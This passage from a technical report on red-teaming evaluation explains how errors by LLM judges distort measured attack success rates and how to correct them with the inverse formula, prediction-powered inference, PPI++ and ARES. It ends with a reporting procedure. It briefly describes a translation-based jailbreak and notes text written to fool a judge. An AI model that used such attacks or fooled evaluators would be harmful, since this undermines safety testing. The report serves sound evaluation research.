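A tester who checked only the judge's accuracy would find it identical for both systems and report a 14-point difference in safety that doesn't exist. Judges' error rates also differ between systems in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models.

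If the judge has the same error rates on both systems, the difference between their expected ASRs is the real difference multiplied by TPR − FPR. The better system still scores better on average, but the gap looks smaller than it is.

Rare successes are much harder to measure. If α is 0.02, TPR is 0.9 and FPR is 0.05, the expected ASR is 0.018 + 0.049 = 0.067, more than three times the true rate. The judge's precision is only 0.27, so most flagged responses are false alarms. If a new defence halved the true rate to 0.01, the expected ASR would fall only to about 0.059. If no attacks succeeded, the expected ASR would still be 0.05.

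The same judge would understate a high success rate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel only when the true rate α equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). For this judge, that value is one third, so the measured ASR is too high when α is below it and too low when α is above it.

### Inverting the formula

If a tester knows the two error rates, solving the equation for α recovers the true rate:

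α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

For System A this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.5, and for System B (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60 = 0.5, so the apparent difference disappears. Lee and colleagues take the formula from epidemiology, where Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test.

A simpler correction multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, as *A Coin Flip for Safety* does. This removes the false alarms but does not add back the missed successes, so it estimates TPR × α instead of α. Gao recommends it for the HarmBench classifier, which missed few successes. In Gao's results, it lowers that classifier's ASR from 53% to about 44%, close to the true 45%. For the prompted Qwen2.5-7B judge, which missed most of the successes, the correction would leave the ASR at about 8%.

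### What a hundred human labels can do

Testers don't know the error rates in advance, so they have to estimate them from responses that people have labelled. Those estimates are uncertain too. With *n* responses scored by the judge, and a labelled set that contains *m*₁ real successes and *m*₀ real failures, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[ASR(1 − ASR)/*n* + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/*m*₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/*m*₁] / (TPR − FPR)².

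The first term shrinks as the judge scores more responses, which costs little. The other two shrink only as people label more.

Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, using 1,000 test responses and 200 labelled ones. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times at each of 21 true rates. A nominal 95% interval based on the judge's raw score almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's errors cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time.

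The corrected intervals can be wide. Lee and colleagues also tested the method on six models from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two responses. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and 10% of the votes as the labelled set, and the intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

Prediction-powered inference uses the labels more efficiently. The tester takes the judge's average over the unlabelled responses and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts on the labelled responses. If the judge's ASR is 26% on the unlabelled responses, and the ASR on the labelled sample is 20% according to people and 24% according to the judge, the estimate is 26 + (20 − 24) = 22%.

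A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight, λ:

estimate = human rate on the labelled sample + λ × (judge's rate on the unlabelled responses − judge's rate on the labelled sample).

Setting λ = 1 gives the original method, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) points out that the estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, even if the judge is biased. A well-chosen λ makes the estimate at least as precise as one based on the human labels alone.

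The next table applies these methods to the invented sample of 100 attacks from the start of the report. In that sample, people found 20 successes and the judge flagged 24 responses, 16 of them correctly. The calculations assume that the sample was drawn at random and that the judge also flags 24% of 1,000 further responses. The intervals use simple approximations.

| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
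|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw ASR on the 1,000 responses | 24% | 21% to 27% |
| The 100 human labels alone | 20% | 12% to 28% |
| Inverse formula | 20% | 10% to 30% |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 20% | 13% to 27% |
| PPI++, λ chosen for precision | 20% | 14% to 26% |

The raw ASR has the narrowest interval, which excludes the human estimate of 20%. The inverse formula does worse than using the labels alone, because it uses them only to estimate the judge's error rates and not to estimate the success rate directly.

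Lee and colleagues work out when the inverse formula beats human labels alone. For a judge that is equally accurate on real successes and real failures, their condition implies a minimum accuracy of about 85%, or about 98% when only 2% of attacks succeed. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was good enough, though GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb for prediction-powered methods, based on the squared correlation between the judge's scores and human scores. A judge is worth using if this value is at least 0.4 and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. The value is 0.43 for the judge in the table, so if that judge has scored a very large number of responses, 100 human labels are as informative as about 175 would be without it. For the judge in the rare-success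 example, the value is 0.23, and 100 labels would be as informative as about 129. Arawjo's software does not calculate any statistics with fewer than 15 human labels.

Judge scores need correction even when they agree closely with human ratings. Arawjo found in simulations that significance tests on raw judge scores produce too many false findings, and that for many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". In one demonstration with real judges, a researcher combines several judges, validates them on separate data and finds substantial agreement with two human raters, but the uncorrected test still produces a false, highly significant difference.

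### Choosing which responses to label

When successes are rare, a random sample contains too few of them to estimate how many the judge misses. At a true rate of 2%, 100 labels would include about two successes. Testers therefore often label more of the responses that the judge flagged. *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of defences for AI agents, sampled equal numbers of predicted successes and failures. Its two judges agreed with the human verdicts on 94% and 98% of the samples. Every error was a false alarm, and flagged runs made up only half of each sample, so 12% of the first judge's "success" verdicts and 4% of the second's were wrong.

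A tester can't calculate TPR and FPR directly from a sample like this. Suppose someone labels 50 flagged and 50 unflagged responses from the rare-success example. On average, about 13 of the flagged responses will be real successes and almost none of the unflagged ones. Taken at face value, the sample implies a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 42%, when the real figures are 90% and 5%. The tester has to weight each group by its share of all the responses:

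α = ASR × precision + (1 − ASR) × share of unflagged responses that are real successes.

The corrected success rate in this example is 0.067 × 0.269 for flagged responses plus 0.933 × 0.002 for unflagged ones, or about 0.02. Estimating the share of successes among unflagged responses still takes many labels, because one missed success in a sample of 50 would raise the corrected rate by almost two percentage points.

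Labelling whichever responses look suspicious is riskier, since nobody knows which responses the sample leaves out. Researchers now use prediction-powered inference widely in AI evaluation, but most versions assume random sampling or another sampling scheme fixed in advance, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Some recent extensions let earlier results influence which responses people label next.

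### ARES: correcting the quality scores

The same method works for quality scores. Saad-Falcon, Potts and colleagues (2023), in *ARES*, used prediction-powered inference to score RAG systems on context relevance, faithfulness and answer relevance. A developer supplies the document collection, at least five example questions with answers, and about 150 or more human-labelled examples. ARES then works in three stages:

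1. A language model writes questions and answers from the documents, along with deliberately bad examples, such as an answer that contradicts its passage.
2. These examples train three small judges, one for each score. Each judge labels a question, passage and answer as good or bad.
3. The judges label a large sample of each system's output, and the human labels correct the averages and supply a 95% interval.

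To test the rankings, Saad-Falcon and colleagues built nine mock systems for each of six datasets by mixing good and bad examples in known proportions, from 70% to 90% good in steps of 2.5 percentage points. With 300 human labels, ARES ranked the systems more accurately than Ragas, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.92 on both context relevance and answer relevance, compared with 0.87 and 0.79 for Ragas. Without the correction, the ARES judges scored 0.88 and 0.89, so most of the improvement on answer relevance came from the trained judges.

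ARES also ranked the nine mock systems better than 150 human labels per system did (1,350 in total), and it used 78% fewer labels. It needed fewer because it used one labelled set for all nine systems. The mock systems drew on the same kinds of good and bad examples, so the judges probably made similar errors on each, but real systems may differ more.

The results on real systems are encouraging, however. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested all nine pairings of three retrievers with three language models, plus one older system. Tau averaged 0.91 for context relevance and 0.97 for answer relevance. The intervals were 7.4 and 6.1 points wide on average and contained the true score more than 95% of the time.

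For faithfulness, they used two existing sets of answers that people had labelled, with 200 labels for the correction.

| Dataset | Judge accuracy | ARES estimate | True share of faithful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia (dialogue) | 62.5% | 47.8% | 45.8% |
| CNN/DM (news) | 84.0% | 83.5% | 85.9% |

The judge was wrong about more than a third of the dialogue answers, yet the estimate for the whole set was within two points of the true value. The correction doesn't show which answers the judge got wrong, so a developer couldn't use these verdicts to block individual answers.

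Saad-Falcon and colleagues varied the number of labels from 25 to 400 and found that ARES needed at least 150. GPT-4's labels worked less well than human labels. The judges still worked when the type of question or document changed moderately, but they failed on other languages (tau of 0.33), computer code (0.28) and fact extraction (0.38).

Correction also can't change what a score measures, so ARES would still give the planted leaflet's answer of 8 g full marks for faithfulness.

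### When correction makes things worse

The inverse formula divides by TPR − FPR, also known as Youden's *J*. When the two rates are close, a small change in the ASR produces a large change in the corrected rate. With a TPR of 0.55 and an FPR of 0.45, an ASR of 0.50 corrects to 0.50, but an ASR of 0.52 corrects to 0.70. If the rates are equal, the judge flags successes and failures equally often, so its verdicts contain no information about α. PPI++ is more robust to a poor judge because the best λ approaches zero as the judge gets worse. The estimate then falls back on the human labels and is no more precise than an estimate from those labels alone.

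Using one system's error rates to correct another's score is a more tempting mistake, since it saves labelling. If a tester measured the judge's errors on System A and used them to correct System B's score, the corrected rate would be (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60 = 0.73. System B's true rate is 0.50, so the corrected estimate is worse than the raw 0.60, and the false gap between the systems widens from 14 points to 23.

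*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this can fail with real data. The study compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers, and Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate. The table gives the estimates with Mistral Large as the judge. A second judge produced the same pattern.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead (points) | 95% interval |
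|---|---|---|
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Inverse formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Inverse formula, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction more than doubled the error and, with high confidence, ranked the wrong model first. Youden's *J* was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, so the judge could barely distinguish Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. PPI++ ranked the models correctly but overestimated the gap between them, and its interval did not contain the true value.

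Fiedler recommends checking whether *J* differs between the systems before using the same error rates for both, but warns that a small difference doesn't prove that doing so is safe. In the case from Chouldechova and colleagues, *J* is 0.60 for both systems, yet using the same error rates turns two equal success rates into 50% and 73%. Testers therefore need to compare TPR and FPR separately.

Error rates can differ just as much between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic and translated the responses back. The refusal-phrase rule gave this attack the highest ASR of the eight attacks (96.0%), while the judge following the StrongREJECT rubric gave it the lowest (2.7%). They examined 50 of the responses from Vicuna and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A false positive rate measured on another attack would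 not have included such responses, nor would it include text written to fool the judge.

Lee and colleagues and Fiedler prefer different methods because they worry about different changes. Lee and colleagues assume that the judge's error rates stay the same while the true success rate differs between the labelled set and the test data, for instance because half the labelled set was chosen to be successes. In that set, the judge from the invented sample (TPR 0.8, FPR 0.1) would report a 45% success rate, while human labels would give 50%. Prediction-powered inference would add the five-point difference to a test ASR of 24% and report 29%, whereas the inverse formula would give the correct rate of 20%. Fiedler's examples concern error rates that change from one system to another, and there the inverse formula can seriously distort the results.

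Red-teaming comparisons change the target model, the attack or both, so it is risky to assume that the scorer's error rates stay the same. Labeling a new random sample of outputs from each system and attack, then applying PPI++, is safer. The inverse formula is more useful when labels already exist for the same system and attack but contain a different proportion of successes than the outputs being evaluated.

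### A reporting procedure

The following order combines recommendations from Chouldechova and colleagues, Nguyen and colleagues, Lee and colleagues, Fiedler and Gao with the sampling points above.

1. Write down what counts as success, which population of requests the result is meant to describe, and whether α refers to one response or to any success in *K* attempts.
2. Read the requests and remove any that a model could answer without meeting the success criterion.
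3. Give every system or attack the same requests, generation settings and number of attempts. Include the unaltered requests, repeated the same number of times, as a baseline.
4. Fix the judge's model, prompt and cutoff before the main run, and save every response and verdict.
5. Draw a random sample from each combination of system and attack, and have people label it without seeing the verdicts. If flagged responses are oversampled, record the proportions and weight the results. If success means any of *K* attempts, check the verdict on the whole goal, because error rates for single responses don't apply to it.
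6. Report TPR, FPR and their difference for each combination, with intervals. If the difference is close to zero, rely on the human labels.
7. Rewrite some responses without changing their content and report how many of the judge's verdicts flip.
8. Publish the raw ASR beside the corrected one, name the correction, and give the number of labels. The interval should include the uncertainty from both the test responses and the labels.
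9. For a comparison, calculate an interval for the difference itself, matching results request by request. If it includes zero, report that the test did not establish which system is safer or which attack is stronger.
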